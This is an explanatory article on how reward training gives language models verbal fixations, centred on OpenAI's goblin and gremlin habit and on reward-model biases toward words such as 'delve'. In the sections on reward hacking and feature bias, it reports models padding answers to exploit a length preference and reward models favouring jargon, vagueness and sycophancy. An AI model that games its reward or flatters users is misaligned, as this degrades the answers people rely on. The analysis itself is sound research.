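# Why reward-trained language models fixate on particular words and concepts, and whether this can be predicted

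## Reward training and what counts as an arbitrary fixation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in stages. In the later stages they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method has improved models at many tasks, but it has also given some of them verbal habits that nobody asked for. For example, from GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. Why the models settled on goblins, and whether anyone could have predicted it before training began, depends on how the training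 works.

### The training sequence

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering the user. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

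Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of the change from a pretrained model to an assistant. Developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count toward the loss. People once wrote most of these examples, but other language models now write many of them. Tülu 3's examples, for instance, came largely from a mix of models that included GPT-4o. A model can therefore pick up another model's vocabulary during SFT, before any reward training.

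Then reinforcement learning begins. The model at this point is the starting model, and the model being trained is the policy, which can be thought of as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses, called rollouts, by random sampling. A reward signal gives each rollout a number, and the algorithm makes the rollouts that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. The slightly changed policy then generates rollouts for new prompts, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds or more.

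Reward training differs from SFT in two ways that matter for odd habits. First, the policy generates the text, so training can only reinforce what it happens to write. Second, the score usually applies to the whole response, with no indication of which words contributed to it.

### Where the score comes from

One of the three main kinds of reward signal comes from a reward model, a network trained on many comparisons between pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. It gives each response a single number. Lambert stresses that this number is a proxy, at best correlated with what users want.

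A second option is to prompt an existing language model to act as judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular task. One rubric in Lambert's book is for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten items require little more than counting, such as whether the response names exactly five. Another asks whether the response conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery". To apply that item, a judge needs some notion of what intriguing writing sounds like, and particular words could plausibly come to stand in for that quality.

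The remaining kind is a programmed check, which runs code against tests or compares a final answer with the known one. It does not score style. A correct answer to a sum earns full marks whether or not the working mentions a goblin, so any habit that grows under such a reward needs an explanation other than the reward favoring it. Developers also combine different kinds of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

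### One prompt, four rollouts

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy writes four rollouts, which score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus that average:

A = r − mean(r)

The update to the model's parameters is proportional to the advantage times the direction that makes the rollout more probable, so a positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it. The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding a KL penalty, as explained below.

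| Rollout | Score | Advantage | Score after KL penalty | Advantage after KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a goblin metaphor | 0.9 | +0.30 | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| Clear and plain | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| Vague | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Partly wrong | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.4 | −0.15 |

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If the best rollout compared air molecules to goblins throwing blue light, training reinforces "goblins" as much as "scatter", even if the judge only liked the clear physics. Over many prompts, this effect averages out if goblins appear as often in poor answers as in good ones. If they appear more often in good answers, training makes them more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the term "hitchhiking" from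 genetics for such cases, in which training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not target.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is about 0.19 here, so the best rollout's advantage becomes 1.6. Scores of 0.63, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 would also give the best rollout an advantage of 1.6. So when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, a judge's slight preference for one phrase can affect the update as much as a real difference in quality would.

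The KL penalty counteracts this movement by penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its strength is set by a coefficient called beta. For a single rollout, the penalty is usually estimated as beta times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy has become 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the goblin answer, while the probabilities of the other three answers have not changed. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the penalty is 0.2 and the goblin answer's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The group average also falls, from 0.6 to 0.55. The goblin answer is now 0.15 above the average instead of 0.3, so training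 still reinforces it, but half as strongly.

Because the penalty depends on a ratio, raising a word to a given frequency incurs a larger penalty if the starting model almost never used the word than if it used it occasionally. However, Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved to programmed checks, and that many developers of reasoning models switch them off entirely.

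### Fixations, and three meanings of "arbitrary"

A fixation here means a word or concept that a trained model uses far more than the task or its designers call for. Judging what counts as "far more" is hard because the right amount depends on the task. A model that writes fantasy stories should mention goblins, for example. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need" and warns that raw frequency does not establish one. It is more useful to compare the word's prevalence, the share of responses that contain it, with its prevalence in text that serves a similar purpose for a similar audience.

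People tend to call such habits arbitrary, which can mean at least three things: that no designer asked for the habit, that it doesn't help the reader, or that another word could as easily have taken its place.

Long-windedness is the clearest case of a habit that is unrequested and unhelpful but not interchangeable with other habits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, reports that reward models reliably score longer responses higher, whether or not they are more helpful or accurate, and that models trained on those scores learn to pad their answers. The reward favours length itself, so no other habit would have satisfied that preference. Anyone who had measured the preference beforehand could have predicted the padding.

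The markers that separate turns in a conversation are arbitrary, but developers choose them and the model needs them. Lambert prints three formats, one of them derived from OpenAI's, that do the same job with different strings. Training can also produce welcome habits that nobody requested. For example, base models rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems can start to write out long chains of reasoning, and their results improve.

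It is harder to say whether the fixation on goblins is arbitrary. The instructions for the nerdy personality asked for playful language but not for creatures, and a single mention of a goblin may be amusing. Whether a pixie would have worked as well has to be tested, because intuition is a poor guide here. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much? (2024)* identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and whose use had spiked in scientific abstracts. The experiments suggested that human evaluators may treat "delve" differently from the others, so the words may not be interchangeable, even though they all seem to belong to the same inflated style.

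Of the three meanings, interchangeability bears most directly on prediction. Someone who examined the reward closely enough could predict the word if the reward scores goblins above every rival image, but not if twenty images score alike. In that case, the winner depends on the starting model's existing tendencies and on chance. The direct test would be to repeat the training from the same starting model with fresh random samples and see whether the same word wins. Lambert puts single experimental runs in research on scaling reinforcement learning at 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time, so few developers will repeat one just to test this.

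### Habits that reward training did not cause

Some of a model's verbal habits predate reward training, and comparing a base model with its finished version can show which ones. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Llama Base with Llama Instruct and finds that almost all of the words earlier researchers had reported as too frequent in machine-written text are more frequent in Instruct. This is strong evidence that pretraining is not the whole explanation. It does not by itself show that the reward is responsible, because Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning as well as training on human preferences. The study also found that people prefer texts with more of these words, which makes preference training the more likely cause. A cleaner test would compare the model immediately before and after reward training, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

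Other oddities are plain faults. Decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, can produce loops or gibberish when its settings are wrong, and corrupted training documents can leave stray fragments in a model's output. Foreign characters in the middle of an English sentence may instead come from the reward, though most engineers would probably check decoding and training data first. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, after training on scores that it gave its own stories. The model's score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and non-English tokens appeared in otherwise fluent stories. The paper attributes both to the reward. The paper's own training scheme, which uses pairwise comparisons and a graded curriculum, brought the repetition score down to 7.52, so reinforcement learning need not make a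 model repeat itself.

A habit caused by a decoding fault should also appear in the starting model under the same settings, and should disappear when the settings change. If the habit instead grows during reinforcement learning, and the rollouts that contain it tend to score higher, the training is the more likely cause.

### Four possible sources

For a habit that does grow in this way there are four places to look, and a single case may involve several of them.

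The reward may favour the word, as OpenAI found with its personality reward and the creature words. This preference can be unintended, because a reward aimed at playfulness can favour whatever tends to accompany playfulness in the responses it scores.

Reward training acts only on rollouts, so its effects depend on what the starting model already says. A word that the policy would write once in a million responses will almost never appear in a rollout, and reward can't make the word more likely until it does. Lambert describes a view of post-training as elicitation, which means amplifying valuable behaviour already in the base model, though he expects this view to hold mainly for lighter training than the largest developers now use. The starting model also determines which words tend to appear in good answers, and so which words training can reinforce even if they didn't help earn the reward.

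Chance also affects which words are reinforced, because four rollouts are a small sample. If the goblin metaphor had appeared in the partly wrong answer about the sky, the same update would have made goblin metaphors less likely. Such accidents mostly cancel out over a long run, but a word can still become more or less common without any preference causing the change.

Finally, developers reuse their models' output as training data. After its main round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had R1 generate responses, filtered them into a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on those and then ran reinforcement learning again. A habit that appears in such responses becomes part of what the next model learns to imitate. OpenAI found mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5. Model output also reaches later models more slowly, through the public web. *Why Does ChatGPT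 "Delve" So Much?* points out that today's language, including its overused words, will be training data for later models, and some of that language already comes from machines.

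## The creature words in OpenAI's models

Most of the evidence about the goblins comes from the post that OpenAI published on 29 April 2026, but people outside the company had already noticed the habit. A day earlier, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a line from OpenAI's standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

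### The rise in ChatGPT

OpenAI first looked into the creature words in November 2025, just after it released GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it now thinks the habit may have started earlier.

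The percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If a word went from appearing in one response in a million to 2.75 in a million, that would also be a 175% increase, but no user would notice it.

Goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it, and each choice placed a different system prompt (a block of instructions) ahead of the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language" to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. The two figures together give the difference in rates:

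(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per response as other responses did.

These shares also put a rough upper limit on how common the word was. If Nerdy responses averaged one goblin each, which would be a great many, other responses would have averaged one goblin per 78 responses, and ChatGPT as a whole about one per 27. The true rates were probably well below that. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that the tic appeared in "almost every user conversation" by the time of GPT-5.4, which is very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures.

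The size of the ratio also casts some doubt on the November figure. At GPT-5.4's rates, if Nerdy went from no users to 2.5% of traffic, total uses of "goblin" would rise by about 190% with no change to the model. OpenAI does not report how many people were using Nerdy when GPT-5.1 came out, so part of the 175% increase could reflect users choosing Nerdy. That is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because LM Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, confirmed the trend from its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (Bowman, 2026) quotes LM Arena's post, which included a plot of successive GPT models' use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll".

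### The comparison of rewards

OpenAI suspected that the words came from the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. The company used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it scored the rollouts with those words higher than the ones without. OpenAI calls this difference in score "uplift".

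The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with creatures scored higher, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) correctly reports, not how much higher they scored. OpenAI has not published the size of the preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a goblin might have added 0.01 to the average score or 0.3, and either could have produced a positive uplift in three quarters of the datasets. Even a small preference could have been enough if OpenAI used an algorithm like GRPO, which magnifies small differences between answers of similar quality.

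The 76.2% is unlikely to be a coincidence. If creature words had no effect on the reward, roughly half the datasets would have shown a positive uplift by chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% after rounding is 21, with 16 of them positive. A fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time, and a larger number of datasets would make chance an even less likely explanation. The calculation assumes that the datasets were independent and that OpenAI did not pick the most striking result from a long list of rewards. The second assumption seems reasonable because the goblins were already known to cluster in Nerdy responses, which made the Nerdy reward an obvious candidate before anyone ran the comparison.

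It is less clear exactly what the reward favoured. Comparing answers to the same task controls for difficulty but not for playfulness. An answer that mentioned a goblin probably contained other jokes too, and the reward was meant to favour jokes. The comparison therefore doesn't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". A more direct test would be to replace each goblin in the same answers with a gnome or a plain comparison and score them again, which OpenAI does not report doing. Training would have made goblins more common in either case, but if the reward only favoured playfulness in general, something other than the reward must explain why the jokes featured goblins.

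### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but users with other settings were also seeing mentions of goblins. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Creature mentions can rise in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be concentrated in the Nerdy personality. Suppose mentions under the prompt go from 1 in 100 responses to 10 in 100, while mentions without it go from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Both rates have risen tenfold, and the Nerdy rate is still a hundred times the other.

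OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. The parallel rise is consistent with this, but another influence in the same training run, such as a second reward with a weaker preference for creatures, could also have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

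*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled test on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers collected answers to ordinary user requests, with a goblin mentioned in every answer, and fine-tuned copies of the models to imitate them. Each copy was trained on the same answers but with a different system prompt. The researchers then counted how often each copy mentioned goblins under prompts it had not seen in training.

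How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers with that prompt and in 50.5% with others, so the habit spread widely. After training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that sentence than with other prompts on average, so the habit hardly spread.

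This counts slightly against OpenAI's account, in which the habit spread from the Nerdy condition during training. The evidence is limited because Zhao and colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, on models far smaller than GPT-5.4. Their test also suggests another way the habit could spread. When they first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, and then on goblin answers under other prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. A few goblins in general-purpose training data might therefore spread the habit more than a great many under the Nerdy prompt.

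OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in the model's answers, and fine-tuning on those answers makes them more common still. This is plausible, but OpenAI does not report how many of the examples came from a model trained with the Nerdy reward, or what share of the data they made up. Its post also doesn't mention any comparison of models trained with and without these examples, which would measure their effect.

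OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses dropped. If everyone who had used Nerdy began to get ordinary responses instead, the earlier shares imply that mentions of goblins fell by about two thirds. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit evidently no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is still unclear whether GPT-5.5 got the habit from reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning examples or both.

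### Why goblins?

The same investigation found that the models also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The fixation may have gone beyond vocabulary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces a drawing that GPT-5.5 made when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it for a unicorn in text characters. The drawing looks more like a goblin, though a single drawing is weak evidence.

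OpenAI does not explain why its models used these creature words rather than others. NDTV Profit's *Ghost In The Code* suggests a link with fantasy fiction and Dungeons & Dragons, both of which people associate with nerds. That would explain the goblins, trolls and ogres, but not the raccoons and pigeons.

Several people commenting on Bowman's post were reminded of old programmers' slang. Engineers have long blamed unexplained faults on gremlins, and one commenter quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome inside the system collects the characters that the user types. This tradition probably helps to explain why a model would associate such words with software bugs. It does not explain why the model favors particular creatures, because gnomes fit the tradition as well as goblins do but are missing from OpenAI's list.

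The examples users reported suggest that tone may matter more than genre. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected several, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "sensible little goblin". A small, scruffy, slightly disreputable animal such as a raccoon or pigeon would suit these sentences about as well as a goblin, and better than a unicorn would. This is a guess from a handful of quotations, and it doesn't explain why goblins came up most often.

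### Raters, coding and Bowman's test

Before OpenAI published its findings, people online proposed other causes. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that models that try hard to write well, without much understanding of good writing, come to rely on one or two tricks. He suspected that a couple of the people rating answers liked goblins and that a quirk of training exaggerated their influence. Amanda Askell of Anthropic hoped that the raters simply loved goblins.

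OpenAI's account supports the claim that the reward contained an exaggerated preference, but it doesn't establish that human raters were responsible. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI never identifies who or what scored the Nerdy answers. The scorer could have been a reward model trained on people's choices, or a language model with a rubric. If a language model did the scoring, the preference for goblins may not have come from any person involved.

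Others suspected that the habit came from coding. Andy Ayrey proposed that heavy training on programming problems had taught the model to call bugs "cursed", as engineers do, and that this had grown into a general tic. Some evidence does connect the habit with technical work. Financial Radars' *OpenAI Chases Goblins, Gremlins From Answers* reports that a Google employee named Barron Roth shared logs in which agents running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" as a casual word for "thing". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was one of the reasons for the ban. But the logs show only where the habit appeared, not what caused it. A tic that began with a personality reward could easily surface in coding sessions, because coding involves many small, annoying problems that need names.

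Bowman tried to get the models to mention goblins directly. He sent four short prompts to five GPT models, ten times each, with reasoning set to high. One prompt asked for a one-word verdict on whether goblins are good or bad. For the other three prompts, the table shows how many of the ten answers mentioned goblins when there was no system prompt.

| Model | "Creature that starts with G" | Favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n" | What to discuss about fantasy and adventure |
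|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bowman concluded that the results were evidence against an effect of reward training, because he would have expected such an effect to show up in them. He thought a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out was a more likely explanation. OpenAI's post contradicted him soon afterwards.

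His results still support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-5.5 does not bring up goblins in most conversations about fantasy. If a model mentions no goblins in ten answers to a prompt, its true rate for that prompt could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. But the test was very unlikely to detect the habit that OpenAI measured. Outside the Nerdy personality, roughly 1.3% of ChatGPT responses at most mentioned goblins. At that rate, ten answers would contain no goblin 88% of the time, and it would take about 230 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

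Bowman's prompts were also a poor match for the habit people complained about, which was using creature metaphors in the middle of longer answers. Three of the four prompts asked for a single word. GPT-5.2 produced by far the most goblins in his test, yet OpenAI saw the large increases in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that naming a goblin on request and using one in an explanation are fairly separate tendencies. One commenter had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and after he told it he liked the goblins, they appeared in every other turn. A better test would ask each model a few hundred ordinary questions, with and without a request for playful language, and count the creature words in the full answers.

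### The fixes

Apart from retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added the ban to the instructions. The ban doesn't change the model itself, and OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction lines about goblins, for anyone who wants the creatures back.

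OpenAI made several changes together, so if a later model mentioned goblins less often, it would be unclear which change had worked. For example, the filter might have reduced the creature words even if the reward had stayed in place. The post gives no figures for any model trained after the fixes.

Filtering particular words may also lead a model to use substitutes. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, predicts that a model prevented from mentioning goblins will find another marker of style. This seems a real risk if developers only filter the words, since many other kinds of scruffy whimsy could earn the same reward. The risk is smaller once the reward is gone. Bogdanovici also lists what OpenAI left out, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and any estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed.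 Without that last estimate, nobody can tell which fix was most worth making.

### Similar habits in Anthropic's models

Other developers' models also return repeatedly to particular subjects, although no published investigation of them is as thorough as OpenAI's. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The model brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When people asked about him, it would give replies like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." It also kept mentioning Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who wrote "What is it like to be a bat?" During discussions of consciousness, Nagel appeared too in the output of a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words.

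About two weeks later, Carrigan (2026) asked in *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel* whether anyone had a plausible explanation. Anthropic had not offered one. Nagel is an obvious person to mention in a conversation about consciousness, so some of his appearances may not be excessive. Fisher is more surprising, but Anthropic reports only that he came up in "several" conversations, without giving a rate. It also warns that the observations in this part of the card are illustrative and may not hold in other settings.

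The card also lists verbal habits, including "genuinely", "wedge" and "belt and suspenders". Anthropic got this list by giving the model access to staff discussions about it and asking it to describe its own patterns. Anthropic cautioned that the model tends to tell overly neat stories.

The figures for emoji are firmer. Anthropic had two copies of each of its models talk freely for 30 turns, 200 times per model. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 and Mythos Preview averaged 37. The older models used stars and infinity signs, while Mythos Preview used waves and seedlings.

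These are absolute counts from the same setting, unlike OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, so differences between users can't explain them. They are probably higher than a user would see, because each copy responds to the other's emoji with more of its own. They show how much such a habit can vary between one developer's models, even neighbouring versions, but Anthropic did not trace the changes to a reward or anything else in training.

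## How a reward comes to favour words nobody asked for

OpenAI found that its Nerdy reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins above answers that didn't, but has not explained how this came about. Researchers know most about rewards that developers fit to people's choices between answers. This fitting process cannot easily distinguish a word that makes an answer better from one that merely tends to appear in better answers.

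### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs the score r, then adjust the network until its scores predict people's choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

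Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The training loss for a comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. Training lowers the total loss over all comparisons.

Each comparison records which answer won but not why. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between playful answers, and the raters care only about jokes. They choose the funnier answer 80% of the time, and they pick at random if the answers are equally funny. In 100 of the pairs, exactly one answer mentions a goblin:

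| Pairs in which one answer mentions a goblin | Number of pairs | Goblin answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| The goblin answer is funnier | 90 | 72 |
| The answers are equally funny | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 77 |

Suppose also that the reward model can detect goblins but not jokes. Its loss is then lowest when it gives goblins a bonus of ln(77/23), or about 1.2 points, which predicts a 77% win rate. The bonus is wrong for the ten pairs with equally good jokes, and it raises the total loss on them by 1.7. But it lowers the total loss on the other ninety by 17.1, so training keeps it.

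Collecting 10,000 comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the goblin answer would still win 77% of the time. The developer needs pairs that differ only in whether they mention a goblin. Adding 1,000 of those would cut the bonus to about 0.1 if raters split evenly on them. Such pairs almost never arise naturally, because two separately sampled answers differ in dozens or hundreds of words.

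A reward model that recognised jokes perfectly would give no bonus for the word "goblin", because the jokes would already explain why those responses won. Real reward models presumably recognise jokes only some of the time. Humour is harder to recognise than a particular word, so "goblin" can keep some weight as a sign that a response contains a joke.

Chance can produce a similar bonus for a rare word. If a word appears on one side of only five pairs, it has about a 19% chance of being on the winning side at least four times, even if no rater cares about it. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so some of them will win this often by chance.

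### Testing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed in little besides one feature. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites should appear in both.

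Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models also scored the pairs. Two were built on Google's Gemma and two on Meta's Llama, and all four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness they differed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people slightly disliked these features and the reward models favoured them. This difference in sign is more important than the difference in size, which the paper describes by calling the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

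The training comparisons are part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 from Skywork, when only one answer used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet people's preference for jargon was weaker in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, than in the training data. Jargon may have tended to come with something people wanted, such as expertise, as goblins came with jokes in the invented example. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that people notice jargon more when it is the only difference.

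A win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 points, but even a small bonus can matter because a reward model gives the same scores every time. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always wins, whether the bonus is 0.18 or 0.01. The correlation of +0.36, like OpenAI's 76.2% for the creature words, is based only on which answer scored higher, so it doesn't show how much higher.

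The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by adding training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

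This is good evidence that the mix of comparisons shapes what a reward model favours. But the added examples always put the feature in the losing answer, so they teach the reward model to penalise it rather than ignore it, and the penalty can be too strong. Disagreement over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

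### "Delve", "nuanced" and the people who rate answers

The features in that study are styles. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University ran two experiments with different designs to test whether people's choices could also explain the overuse of particular words.

Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, where the frequency of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in the first months of 2024. The researchers looked for an explanation in possible training data, including other scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, but ChatGPT-3.5 used words such as "delves" far more often than they appeared in any of these sources.

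They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common. They found no support for it in the International Corpus of English, but this was a weak test because most of the corpus's national samples contain about a million words. At the word's 2020 rate in PubMed, a sample that size would contain "delve" in any form about once, so even a country that used it three times as often would be hard to detect.

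For the experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each paper in a set. One had to include at least three of the 21 words that Juzek and Ward had identified as overused, and the other had to avoid them all. The researchers recruited 201 people in India to choose between the two. Over the 607 usable choices, people chose the abstracts without the words slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

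People seem to have reacted differently to "delve" than to the other overused words. In half of the pairs, "delve" appeared in the opening sentence of the abstract heavy in overused words. People chose the other abstract in these pairs about 58% of the time, a statistically significant preference. In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstract heavy in overused words, but not significantly.

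Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of machine writing. They also think forcing words into abstracts made some of the abstracts worse. For example, "surpasses" reads badly in an abstract if the paper doesn't report one thing exceeding another. That problem could have hidden a general preference for the words, but it does not obviously explain why "delve" did worse than the others.

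The experiment's timing also means that its result does not rule out human preference as the original cause. People had already been complaining about "delve" online when the experiment was run, but the raters whose choices shaped ChatGPT-3.5 had worked before the word became notorious. They might have liked it even though the later participants distrusted it.

The later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided forcing words into the text. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and the researchers discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. They selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the words that Instruct uses more than its base model does and the other had few. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where companies often hire raters; 90% were in Africa. After excluding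 participants who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the researchers had 4,039 choices between paired abstracts.

People chose the word-heavy abstract 52.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave an estimate of 0.524 and a z-score of 33.2, which implies a standard error of about 0.016. But that z-score measures the estimate's distance from zero, and a person with no preference would score 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the z-score is about 1.5, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

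"Nuanced" had the largest relative increase of any word in the study between the base model and Instruct, from 0.6 to 51.4 per million. But people chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. The researchers suggest that "nuanced" may have become another giveaway. They noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

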